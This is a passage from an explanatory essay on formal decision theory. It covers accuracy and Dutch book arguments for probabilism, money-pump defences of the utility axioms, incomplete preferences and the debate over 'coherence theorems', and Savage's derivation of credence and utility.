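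A graph with her credence in rain on one axis and her credence in no rain on the other shows where the missing 0.02 comes from. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent credences lie on the straight line between them. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the step from one to the other meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to that truth, plus the square of the step, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more propositions, the line becomes a flat-sided solid whose corners are possible truths, and moving to its nearest point still brings the agent closer to every corner.

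De Finetti had already proved this for squared error, treating the score as a fine. In his game, a miser receives a dollar, announces a number for each proposition and later pays a penalty. If the penalty is half the total squared error, announcing 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain costs 10 cents if it rains and 50 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.7 and 0.3 would cost one cent less either way. De Finetti could choose any penalty, because a miser will try to avoid all of them. Joyce has a harder task, because he must show that the score measures something a believer should care about.

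The choice of measure matters a great deal. If inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth, without the squaring, then 0.6 and 0.6 score 1 in either case, as 0.5 and 0.5 do, and no coherent credences dominate them. This measure gives an absurd result for a fair die. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce considers someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face. Whichever face comes up, the total distance from the truth is 5/6 + 5 × 1/6 = 10/6. Someone who is certain that none of the six faces will come up has a total of 1, so they always score as less inaccurate even though their belief is impossible.

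In his first paper, Joyce ruled out such measures with six conditions. One implies that if two different sets of credences are equally accurate, a compromise halfway between them is more accurate than either. Another requires any two mirror-image compromises between two such sets to be equally accurate. Patrick Maher and Allan Gibbard objected to this symmetry condition, and Joyce later conceded that his conditions were stronger than necessary and not all well justified.

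The usual general theorem places three conditions on the scoring rule, all covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. The rule must be additive, meaning the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each credence. It must be continuous, so that the penalty doesn't jump when a credence changes slightly. It must also be strictly proper, meaning any agent with coherent credences expects them to score better than any others. Under any such rule, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set.

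Squared error and logarithmic scores are strictly proper. Under squared error, if the walker's credence in rain is 0.6, she expects a credence of c to incur a penalty of 0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c², which is smallest when c = 0.6. Under plain distance, the expected penalty is 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.6 − 0.2c, which is smallest when c = 1, so she would expect to do better by becoming certain of rain without any new evidence.

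Strict propriety might seem to assume what the theorem is supposed to prove, because it favours coherent agents from the start. Joyce answers that for any set of probabilities, an agent could learn that they are the objective chances and have no other relevant information. Those probabilities would then be the right credences, so a good scoring rule shouldn't exclude them in advance. That is hard to dispute, but it only shows that coherent credences are sometimes permissible. To get strict propriety, Joyce also needs the claim that an agent with rational credences never expects other credences to be more accurate, and Maher rejects that claim.

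Joyce therefore offers a second theorem, for propositions exactly one of which is true, such as the six faces of the die. It drops the requirements of additivity and strict propriety. The rule must be finite and continuous, and the score must improve whenever credences move closer to the truth. In addition, no other set of credences may score at least as well as a coherent set in every possible case. Joyce's published wording allowed another set to tie with a coherent one in every case, but he later corrected it because the proof needs the stronger condition.

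The accuracy argument doesn't require a bookie, prices or a rule for adding up bets, but it does assume that the facts stay the same whichever credences the walker adopts. If adopting 0.5 and 0.5 would itself change the chance of rain, comparing the two scores is no longer enough to determine which credences the walker should have.

### Bets before and after learning

None of this restricts how credences change over time. The standard rule is conditionalization, under which an agent that learns E and nothing more sets its new credence in A equal to its old credence in A given E. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to update in any other way.

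Suppose the walker has credence 0.5 that noon will be cloudy and credence 0.6 in rain given a cloudy noon, but plans to raise her credence in rain to 0.8 if she sees clouds. In the morning the bookie buys a ticket on rain from her for 60 cents, and she agrees to cancel the sale and refund the money if noon is clear. They also bet 10 cents at even odds, with the walker backing clouds. If noon is cloudy, she buys back the ticket for 80 cents, which she now considers a fair price. She loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 cents on the side bet. If noon is clear, she refunds the 60 cents and loses the side bet. Either way, she ends the day 10 cents down. If she planned instead to move to a credence below 0.6 on seeing clouds, the bookie would reverse the trades.

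*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) identifies two assumptions behind this Dutch book. The things the agent might learn must exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent must never be mistaken about what it has learned. The bookie also has to know how many bets he will make, which he may not if the agent could wake up twice with the same evidence. Another difficulty is that the price an agent would pay for a conditional ticket can differ from its conditional probability. Hájek describes someone who thinks that, if the CIA is spying on her, she will probably never know it. She would still pay a high price for a ticket on "I know the CIA is spying on me" that is valid only if they are, because learning that the ticket is valid would tell her that they are spying.

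The philosopher David Christensen doubts that the walker's loss shows any irrationality, because a husband and wife with different credences can also lose money jointly without either being irrational. Briggs replies that people can plan or draw inferences only if their earlier and later credences agree more than two strangers' credences do.

Bas van Fraassen used a similar but more problematic Dutch book to defend a principle called Reflection: on the supposition that you will later have credence r in a proposition, your credence in it now should be r. Christensen's counterexample is a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone's credence this morning that she will take LSQ tonight is 0.5. She shouldn't believe that she will be able to fly if she takes it, but without that belief the bookie can exploit her. In the morning she sells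 him, for almost nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if she can fly and is valid only if she takes the drug. She also bets about 50 cents at even odds that she will take it. If she does, she wins that bet but buys the ticket back for 99 cents. She loses about 50 cents whether or not she takes the drug.

Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, points out that a "guaranteed" loss could mean a loss in every possible world, or only in every world where the agent has the credences it actually has. Suppose an agent's credence in rain is 0.5, but it is only 90% sure that this is its credence. It will sell for 90 cents a ticket that pays $1 if its credence in rain is 0.5. In every world where it has its actual credences, it must pay out the $1, so it loses 10 cents. On the second reading, imperfect self-knowledge is therefore enough for a Dutch book. Mahtani finds no satisfactory way to choose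 between these and several other readings, and concludes that neither Dutch book theorems nor accuracy theorems can justify any principle of rationality. That seems too strong for the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, who loses money on both of these readings. But when the bets are about the agent's own beliefs, whether it is open to a Dutch book can depend on the reading.

Briggs uses the difference between the two readings to sort Dutch books. The test is to hold the agent's actual bets fixed and check how they would turn out in other worlds, including worlds where its credences are different. The two weather tickets together cost $1.20 and pay $1 in every world, so that book exposes incoherence. Lewis's book does too, once we set aside worlds that contradict what the agent has learned. Suppose the woman in the LSQ case never takes the drug. She has made only the morning bets, which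 have cost her 50 cents, but in a world where she took the drug and still couldn't fly, those bets would have won her 50 cents. The bookie was sure of his profit only because, in that world, the drug would have led her to make one more bet.

Briggs says this second kind of book reveals self-doubt, the suspicion that one's own credences are or will be incoherent. Self-doubt is not a fault when the danger is real, as it often is for an agent that others can drug, deceive or reprogram. Such an agent needs to follow Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise it should correct for the error it expects. In one of Briggs's examples, adapted from Maher, a magician named Persi is about to report on a coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows how the coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of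 whatever he says. Reflection requires your current credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, to be 1. The corrected figure is 0.95, the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing.

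## Deriving utility from preferences between gambles: von Neumann and Morgenstern

The Dutch book argument derives probabilities from how an agent values bets. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that instead takes probabilities as given and derives utilities. As Schwarz explains in the textbook chapter *Preference*, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto had argued that choices reveal only the order of someone's preferences, not the sizes of the gaps between utilities, which expected utility depends on. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured these gaps by also looking at choices between gambles.

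### Reading utilities off gambles

A gamble here is a set of prizes with known chances. Suppose the walker can win a weekend in Paris, a restaurant dinner or nothing, and likes them in that order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so we can assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to Paris. If she prefers the dinner to a 10% chance of Paris, prefers a 30% chance of Paris to the dinner, and is indifferent between the dinner and a 20% chance of Paris, the dinner has a utility of 0.2. If she likes a month in Japan better than Paris, and is indifferent between Paris for certain and an even chance of Japan, Japan has a utility of 2.

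We can now predict other choices. A gamble with equal chances of the dinner and Paris has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, so she should like it exactly as much as a 60% chance of Paris. She might not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that all such predictions come out right if and only if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, which must hold for any gambles A, B and C:

- Completeness: she can rank any two gambles, if only as equally good.
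- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers "A with chance p, otherwise C" to "B with chance p, otherwise C", for any p above 0 and below 1.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

Continuity ensures an indifference point, such as the 20% for the dinner. Independence, together with the other axioms, lets us replace the dinner with a 20% chance of Paris inside any larger gamble. The equal chance of dinner or Paris then becomes a 10% plus a 50% chance of Paris, or 60% in total. Every gamble between nothing and Paris reduces to a single chance of Paris in the same way, and that chance is its expected utility. The reduction assumes that she cares only about the final chances, not about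 how many stages produce them. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom, while other versions build it into the definition of a gamble. The mathematics is not in doubt, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

### A possible circle

The 20% in this example is a known chance, and the method works only if the walker's credence matches it. The theorem doesn't cover her choice about the umbrella unless she already has a probability for rain.

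An agent might hope to justify her probabilities with the Dutch book argument, but that argument assumes that she prices each bet at its expected value. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) examines this premise, under the name Ramsey's Thesis, for an agent that is neutral about risk and values every extra unit of some good equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem presupposes probabilities, so combining the two arguments doesn't help someone who doubts both probabilities and utilities. Savage avoids this circularity by deriving both from a single preference ranking, and Demski has looked for a generalized Dutch book argument that would do the same.

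### Cyclic preferences

The theorem shows what follows from the axioms but gives no reason to obey them. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to supply reasons by finding, for each axiom, a series of offers that exploits anyone who violates it. He requires the agent to know as much about the coming offers as the trader does.

By this standard, the simplest money pump fails. The drinker prefers coffee to tea, water to coffee and tea to water. She can foresee that if she trades coffee for water, she will then pay a penny to get her tea back. She prefers coffee to having tea and a penny less, so she trades her tea for coffee and stops there.

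The trader can succeed by asking for the penny first. He offers to let her keep her tea and make no more offers if she pays him a penny. If she refuses, he will offer water for the tea, and if she refuses that, coffee for the tea. She knows that she would accept the coffee. Refusing the water would therefore leave her with coffee, and she prefers water, so she would take it. Refusing to pay would then leave her with water, and she prefers tea minus a penny, so she pays. She could have kept the tea without paying by refusing every offer.

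This pump works only against cycles, and Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that transitivity can fail without one. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between neighbouring amounts, so the pump has nothing to work on. Gustafsson converts her preferences into a cycle by letting a ball from an urn decide how much sugar she gets:

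| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble 2 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |
| Gamble 3 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |

Gamble 1 is as good as gamble 2 if the ball is red or white, and better if it is blue. If she always prefers a gamble that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better, she prefers 1 to 2, and by the same reasoning 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The trader can then charge her to keep gamble 1. Gustafsson's full defence of transitivity also relies on completeness, because an agent may violate transitivity by having no view at all about one of the pairs.

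### Independence and the two-stage pump

Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each. They are similar to the preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous.

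Suppose someone with these preferences holds a ticket that gives her a coin toss for $3 million if a die shows 1 to 4, and nothing otherwise. Before the roll, a trader offers to go away for $10. If she refuses and the die shows 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows that she would accept, so refusing to pay gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her ticket's one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $10, so she pays. She could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers. Demski suspected that an exploitation argument could defend independence, and this money pump largely provides one.

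This argument for independence shows only that an agent can be exploited if mixing in C reverses its preference. An agent that prefers A to B but becomes indifferent once C is mixed in also violates independence. To show that this agent can also be exploited, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and a principle about gambles that differ only in how good one prize is.

Someone may also deny that an apparent violation is real. In an example from Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. Independence requires her to rank the toss below giving it to Ben. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, finds nothing irrational in valuing fairness, and the violation disappears if "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a separate outcome.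 But if every such redescription is allowed, no behaviour violates any axiom. Gustafsson would count two outcomes as distinct only when a rational agent could prefer one to the other. An observer would then have to judge which preferences are rational before testing whether an agent obeys the axioms.

A more general objection is that an agent could resolve to refuse every offer and stick to it. Gustafsson replies that the drinker would then be turning down coffee at the last step when she prefers it to tea. If she instead makes herself unable to accept, she is using an option that the original problem didn't include, and in some version of the problem that option will cost more than a penny. He wants to show that the preferences are irrational, so one possible case is enough. Someone predicting a program that can easily rewrite itself should care more about the cases the program will actually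 encounter.

### Continuity

Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. She will pay a fixed sum to remove a tiny risk of death, and she will pay the same sum if the risk is a thousand or a million times smaller. A trader can therefore collect that sum while giving her almost nothing in return. But he always has to give her a slightly better chance of survival, which she wants, so she never suffers a sure loss. Gustafsson calls this only "almost" a money-pump argument.

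We can still describe her preferences with numbers if we give her two utilities, one for survival and one for candy, and use the second only when the chances of survival are equal. But the second utility will hardly ever matter, since most real choices change the risk of death at least a little.

### Completeness

The economist Robert Aumann, who studied utility without the completeness axiom, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the utility axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows how a gap differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose the first pot if we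 add a dollar to it. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg.

The test shows a gap only if we assume that indifference is transitive, because the coffee drinker who can't taste one lump of sugar also stays indifferent after a small change. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which conditions of this kind the argument requires. Forced choices are even less informative, because an agent with a gap will still pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this problem for the human judgements that developers use to train AI systems, since the people giving them usually can't answer that two options are incomparable.

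A gap in an agent's preferences allows her to make trades that leave her worse off, but doesn't force her to. Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg minus a dollar A−. The egg's owner prefers A to A−, but can't rank B against either. She might trade A for B, since she doesn't prefer A, and then trade B for A−, since she doesn't prefer B. She would then have the egg back and a dollar less. Thornley suggests preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, she would refuse to trade B for A− because she has already given up A, which she prefers to A−.

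The policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. It could force her to only if every option left were worse than something she had turned down, and she would have avoided getting there.

Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to force the loss. The trader makes up to four offers, and the process ends as soon as she accepts one:

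1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving her with the album minus $1, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so Gustafsson concludes that she should accept the album. At the second offer she is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg minus $2, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays the dollar.

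Thornley's policy removes both risks. Once she has turned down the album, she won't take the album minus a dollar, and once she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. She can refuse all four offers and keep the egg. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required sticking to such plans, but he denies that it does. By the fourth offer, she can no longer get the album on its own, so he treats her earlier refusal of it as a sunk cost. He may be right that ignoring the policy isn't irrational, but following it isn't irrational either, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can still avoid the loss.

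John Wentworth once described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and saw no way to exploit it. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences lead to dominated choices, meaning choices that are worse than an available alternative by the agent's own preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves that they need not. His agents choose among acceptable plans and avoid any plan that was worse than another available earlier. They never accept a sure loss, even under uncertainty, and their preferences don't have to be transitive as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

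The repair requires memory. If the owner forgets that she gave up the egg, she may buy it back for a dollar. The repair also makes her look more decisive than she is, because after trading the egg for the album she acts as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Petersen shows that such effects never fill in all the gaps in an agent's preferences when it meets options it had not foreseen, and that they don't arise at all if no new options appear. A reply to his *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that he has only moved the filling-in to the first step, when the agent picks a plan. An observer who sees a single series of choices can't tell whether this objection is right, because those choices don't show which other plans the agent would have accepted.

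An agent with incomplete preferences can still be described numerically, but less precisely. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a related set of axioms and gets a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent prefers one option to another only when every expected utility in the set ranks it higher. For the egg's owner, some utilities in the set would put the egg well above the album and others well below it, so adding a dollar would not create a preference between them.

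### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley also disputes a broader claim, common in AI safety, that theorems show any agent is liable to make dominated choices unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He argues that no such theorem exists. Dominated choices do not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, or in those of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorem concern beliefs. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does show that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

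In the comments on the essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that all theorems have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other. If no series of switches that ends where it began makes the agent pay more than it receives, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles is far from enough to show that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah acknowledged that requiring a price for every switch assumes completeness, and that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd. Another commenter compared Thornley's claim to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, just because someone can question their assumptions.

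The comparison is fair as a complaint about the title, but the missing assumption matters. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely and proves that it is false in general. Thornley and Shah agree on the narrower claim that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if its preferences are complete and transitive and it avoids dominated choices. They also agree that coherence arguments can't show that an AI system will have goals.

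## Deriving probability and utility from choices between acts: Savage

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method works only for an agent that already has probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from a single ranking of acts. An observer can apply his theorem using only the agent's preferences between acts, without already knowing its beliefs.

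### States, consequences and acts

Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, retell one of Savage's examples. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish the omelet. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, is still in its shell.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
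| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The table's columns are states and its entries are consequences. For Savage, an act is a row, a function that assigns a consequence to every state, and an event is a set of states. Savage derives credences only for events, so John gets no credence in "John breaks the egg into the bowl". The table also assumes that what John does has no bearing on whether the egg is good. That assumption is in doubt in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.

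Savage's ranking covers far more than John's three acts. For any two acts and any event, it includes the act that matches the first if the event occurs and the second if it doesn't. For every consequence, it also includes a constant act, which yields that consequence in every state.

### The seven postulates

Savage calls his axioms postulates. In plain words, they are:

1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
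2. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are.
3. If the agent prefers one consequence to another, it also prefers getting the first to getting the second when a particular event occurs, unless it treats that event as impossible.
4. If the agent would rather bet on one event than on another, it would still rather do so when the prize is different.
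5. The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
6. If the agent prefers one act to another, then for any consequence, however good or bad, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events so that substituting that consequence in any one of them, in either act, leaves the preference unchanged.
7. If, given some event, an act is at least as good as each consequence that a second act could yield there, it is at least as good as the second act given that event.

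The second postulate plays the same role as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and people with Allais's preferences violate it. The third fails if we describe consequences too coarsely. An umbrella is better than sunglasses in the rain and worse in the sun, so "holding an umbrella" can't be a consequence, though "staying dry" perhaps can. The sixth resembles the continuity axiom. Someone who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar violates it. However finely we divide the states, at least one part will be possible, and if taking two bars means death in that part, she will prefer one bar.

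### A likelihood ranking that no probability matches

The first stage of Savage's proof turns preferences between bets into a ranking of events by likelihood. If John prefers a bet that pays $10 if the egg is good to one that pays $10 if it is rotten, he considers the egg more likely to be good. The fourth postulate ensures that the ranking is the same for any other prize.

The resulting ranking meets conditions that de Finetti had proposed for comparisons of likelihood. It is complete and transitive, no event ranks below the impossible event, and the certain event ranks above the impossible one. Adding the same extra possibilities to both sides of a comparison leaves the order unchanged. If John thinks horse A is more likely to win a race than horse B, he must also think a win by A or a third horse, C, is more likely than a win by B or C.

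De Finetti conjectured that every ranking that meets these conditions matches some probability. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved him wrong with a counterexample that has only five possibilities. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) presents the counterexample as four comparisons, which we can read as opinions about a five-horse race.

| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner | Weight on each side |
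|---|---|---|
| C | A, B | 7 |
| B, D | A, C | 9 |
| A, E | B, C | 12 |
| A, B, C | D, E | 14 |

One way to complete the ranking is to give horses A to E weights of 2, 5, 7, 4 and 10, order events by total weight, and break ties as the table shows. The only ties are the four in the table and those we get by adding the same horses to both sides. The bettor's ranking then meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no probability matches it. If one did, the probabilities in the left column would add up to less than those in the right. But each column contains A, B and C twice and D and E once, so the two totals must be equal.

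She can also lose money. Suppose she holds four tickets, one on each event in the left column, and each pays $1 if the event includes the winner. If she will pay a little to swap each ticket for the one on its right, she will pay four times and end up with the same total payout as before, $2 if A, B or C wins and $1 if D or E does. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) proves that a probability matches a finite ranking of this kind exactly when no series of such swaps leads back to where it started. A matching probability always exists when there are fewer than five possibilities (*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, 2011).

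The bettor's irregularity is slight. An observer who attributed credences of 2/28, 5/28, 7/28, 4/28 and 10/28 to her would correctly predict all her comparisons except those between events that these credences make equally likely. Still, she violates none of the conditions that seem obvious for comparing likelihoods, so those conditions aren't enough to show that a reasonable agent's beliefs are probabilities.

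### From the ranking to numbers

Savage's sixth postulate excludes this bettor. It implies that whenever one event is more likely than another, we can divide the states into events so unlikely that adding any one of them to the less likely event doesn't change the order. Five horses are too few for such a division. She could get smaller events by adding coin tosses to the race, but if her extended ranking satisfied Savage's postulates, a probability would match it and therefore the original ranking too. No probability matches all four of her comparisons, so she would have to give one up.

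Small events can be used to measure the walker's credences. Suppose she considers all 1,024 sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on 614 of them, but would rather bet on 615 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 0.5996 and 0.6006. Each further toss halves this range, so as the number of tosses grows without limit, only one number fits all her preferences.

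Savage constructs equally likely events instead of assuming that the agent already considers some coin fair. He splits an event into two parts and a leftover, so that either part together with the leftover is at least as likely as the other part. He then repeatedly moves pieces of the leftover into the two parts, so that what remains is never more likely than what he has just moved. After infinitely many steps the two parts are equally likely, and he can keep halving them to get a probability scale as fine as he likes.

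This construction works only if the result of infinitely many steps is an event that the agent can rank, so the agent needs at least as many events as there are real numbers. Savage found this requirement peculiar but saw no way around it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by stopping after finitely many steps, when all the leftovers together are negligible compared with any single part. They prove that roughly equal parts are enough to fix a unique probability, and that the agent can manage with countably many events. The agent may then have no event with a credence of exactly 1/2.

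Without the sixth postulate, a ranking of infinitely many events may not determine a person's credences, as an example from Wakker's *Misunderstandings about Savage (1954)* shows. In the example, a dart lands somewhere on a line. One person gives credence 2/3 to its hitting the exact midpoint and spreads the other 1/3 evenly along the line. She ranks any stretch that includes the midpoint above any that doesn't, and otherwise ranks longer stretches higher. Someone who gives the midpoint 3/4 and spreads the other 1/4 evenly along the line has exactly the same ranking.

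Once the agent's probabilities have been derived, its utilities can be derived much as they were for gambles. An act with finitely many consequences can now be treated as a gamble whose chances are the agent's own credences, and the first six postulates imply that the agent ranks such gambles by expected utility. The seventh extends this result to acts with infinitely many consequences. Savage concludes that an agent that satisfies all seven postulates prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

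John's kitchen doesn't meet these conditions. If he considers both states possible, no event he considers possible is less likely than the less likely state, so his preferences violate the sixth postulate however sensible they are. *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* raises the related objection that an observer could derive credences in Savage's way only from infinitely many choices, which nobody can make. Later theorems cover finite sets of states, but according to Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), they typically require a rich set of consequences instead, such as every sum of money within some range.

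### Acts that nobody could perform

John's table contains six different consequences. If any of them can go with either state, he has 36 acts to rank, but he can perform only three. One of the acts he can't perform is the constant act that yields a six-egg omelet in both states. If the sixth egg is rotten, he would have to make a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. In another of Savage's examples, someone buys a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit and ends up sitting on the beach while her friends swim. The corresponding constant act would give her a refreshing swim even in that situation.

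Gaifman and Liu accept that John can imagine a miraculous omelet, but they object that he would have to take the miracle seriously enough to rank it alongside his real options. Describing consequences more finely makes the problem worse. The mother with one treat and two children obeys independence if "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" counts as a separate consequence. But Savage then requires her to rank an act that yields this consequence even in states where nobody tosses a coin.

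Gaifman and Liu's repair uses only two constant acts, one better than the other. Suppose that for John these are "nothing changes", with utility 0, and "John finds $20", with utility 1. Bets with these two prizes are enough to determine his credences. Suppose his credence that the egg is good is 0.8. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, we offer it to him only in the state where it is possible, so he never has to consider what a good omelet made with a rotten egg would be worth. If he values "a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, otherwise nothing changes" exactly as much as a 0.4 chance of $20, the omelet's utility is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

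The repair covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which Gaifman and Liu consider enough for any practical decision. It still leaves some acts that John can't perform. Mixing his three original acts gives nine, including "break the egg into the bowl if it is good and throw it away if it is rotten", which he can't do without knowing whether the egg is good. Assuming such acts seems a much smaller demand than assuming the miracle, since each consequence is possible in the state where the act produces it. The repair also relies on the $20 being worth the same to John in every state.

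### Credences that rest on a convention

Suppose a homeowner by a river is indifferent between winning $1,000 if it floods this year and winning $1,000 if it doesn't. By Savage's method, her credence in a flood is 1/2. But after a flood she would have repairs to pay for, so money might be worth twice as much to her. In that case, a credence of 1/3 would explain the same indifference. Below, u stands for the utility of any consequence in the first description, where her credence is 1/2.

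| | No flood | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| First description: credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First description: utility | u | u |
| Second description: credence | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second description: utility | 3u/4 | 3u/2 |
| Credence times utility, in either description | u/2 | u/2 |

Expected utility is a sum of these products, so the two descriptions imply the same choices in every case she could face. Baccelli explains that the same method works for any other credences that are above zero in every state. We multiply each utility by the old credence in its state and divide by the new one. We could describe all the agents that satisfy Savage's postulates as having the same credences and differing only in what they care about.

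Savage's probability is therefore unique only if we adopt the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state. His third and fourth postulates don't guarantee this, though they appear to, because they exclude only some of the alternatives. In the second description, the order of the consequences and of the utility gaps between them is still the same in every state. Baccelli argues that stricter postulates of the same kind wouldn't help, because preferences between acts can't reveal whether all the utilities in a state are scaled up. De Finetti's betting prices have the same weakness.

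We can't even tell from an agent's preferences which states she considers impossible. If she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after her death, she may be certain that she will never die, or she may not care about money she can't spend. Her desires are easier to identify. In every state that Savage's method doesn't count as impossible, we can tell which consequences she prefers and how the differences in utility between them compare, whatever credences we assign her.

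Baccelli adds a second source of ambiguity, utilities that depend on the act. Suppose a manager is choosing between contracts whose pay depends on which of three levels company profit reaches. One contract pays 49, 25 or 1. If she values every unit of pay equally and has credences of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 in the three levels, the contract is worth as much to her as a guaranteed 25.

She might instead believe that signing this contract would make her work harder and raise the chance of high profits. Suppose her credences would then be 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. We can represent the burden of the extra effort by making her utility the square root of her pay. The contract's expected utility is then 7 × 12/35 + 5 × 17/35 + 1 × 6/35 = 5, which is the square root of 25, so the contract is again worth a certain 25. A second contract, which pays 2, 2 or 32, is worth 8 on the original credences. It is also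 worth 8 if signing it changes her credences to 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and her utility to the base-2 logarithm of her pay.

If the two changes cancel out like this for every contract, she satisfies all of Savage's postulates even though she thinks her choice affects the state. This is unusual, because an agent that believes it has this kind of influence will usually violate some postulate. But it means an observer can't conclude that an agent regards the states as independent of its acts just because the agent satisfies every postulate.

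### Being representable and having credences

Rescaling credences, as with 1/(1 − p) − 2, creates a similar ambiguity even if utilities stay the same across states and acts. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda (2000) used such a rescaling to argue that being representable as having probabilities isn't the same as having them. His example replaces each credence p with 9p + 1, so impossible propositions get 1 and certain ones get 10. The walker's credences of 0.6 and 0.4 become 6.4 and 4.6. To evaluate an act, she multiplies each new number by the utility in its column, subtracts that utility and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving it scores (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36. These are nine times the original scores of 5 and 4, so she makes the same choices as before.

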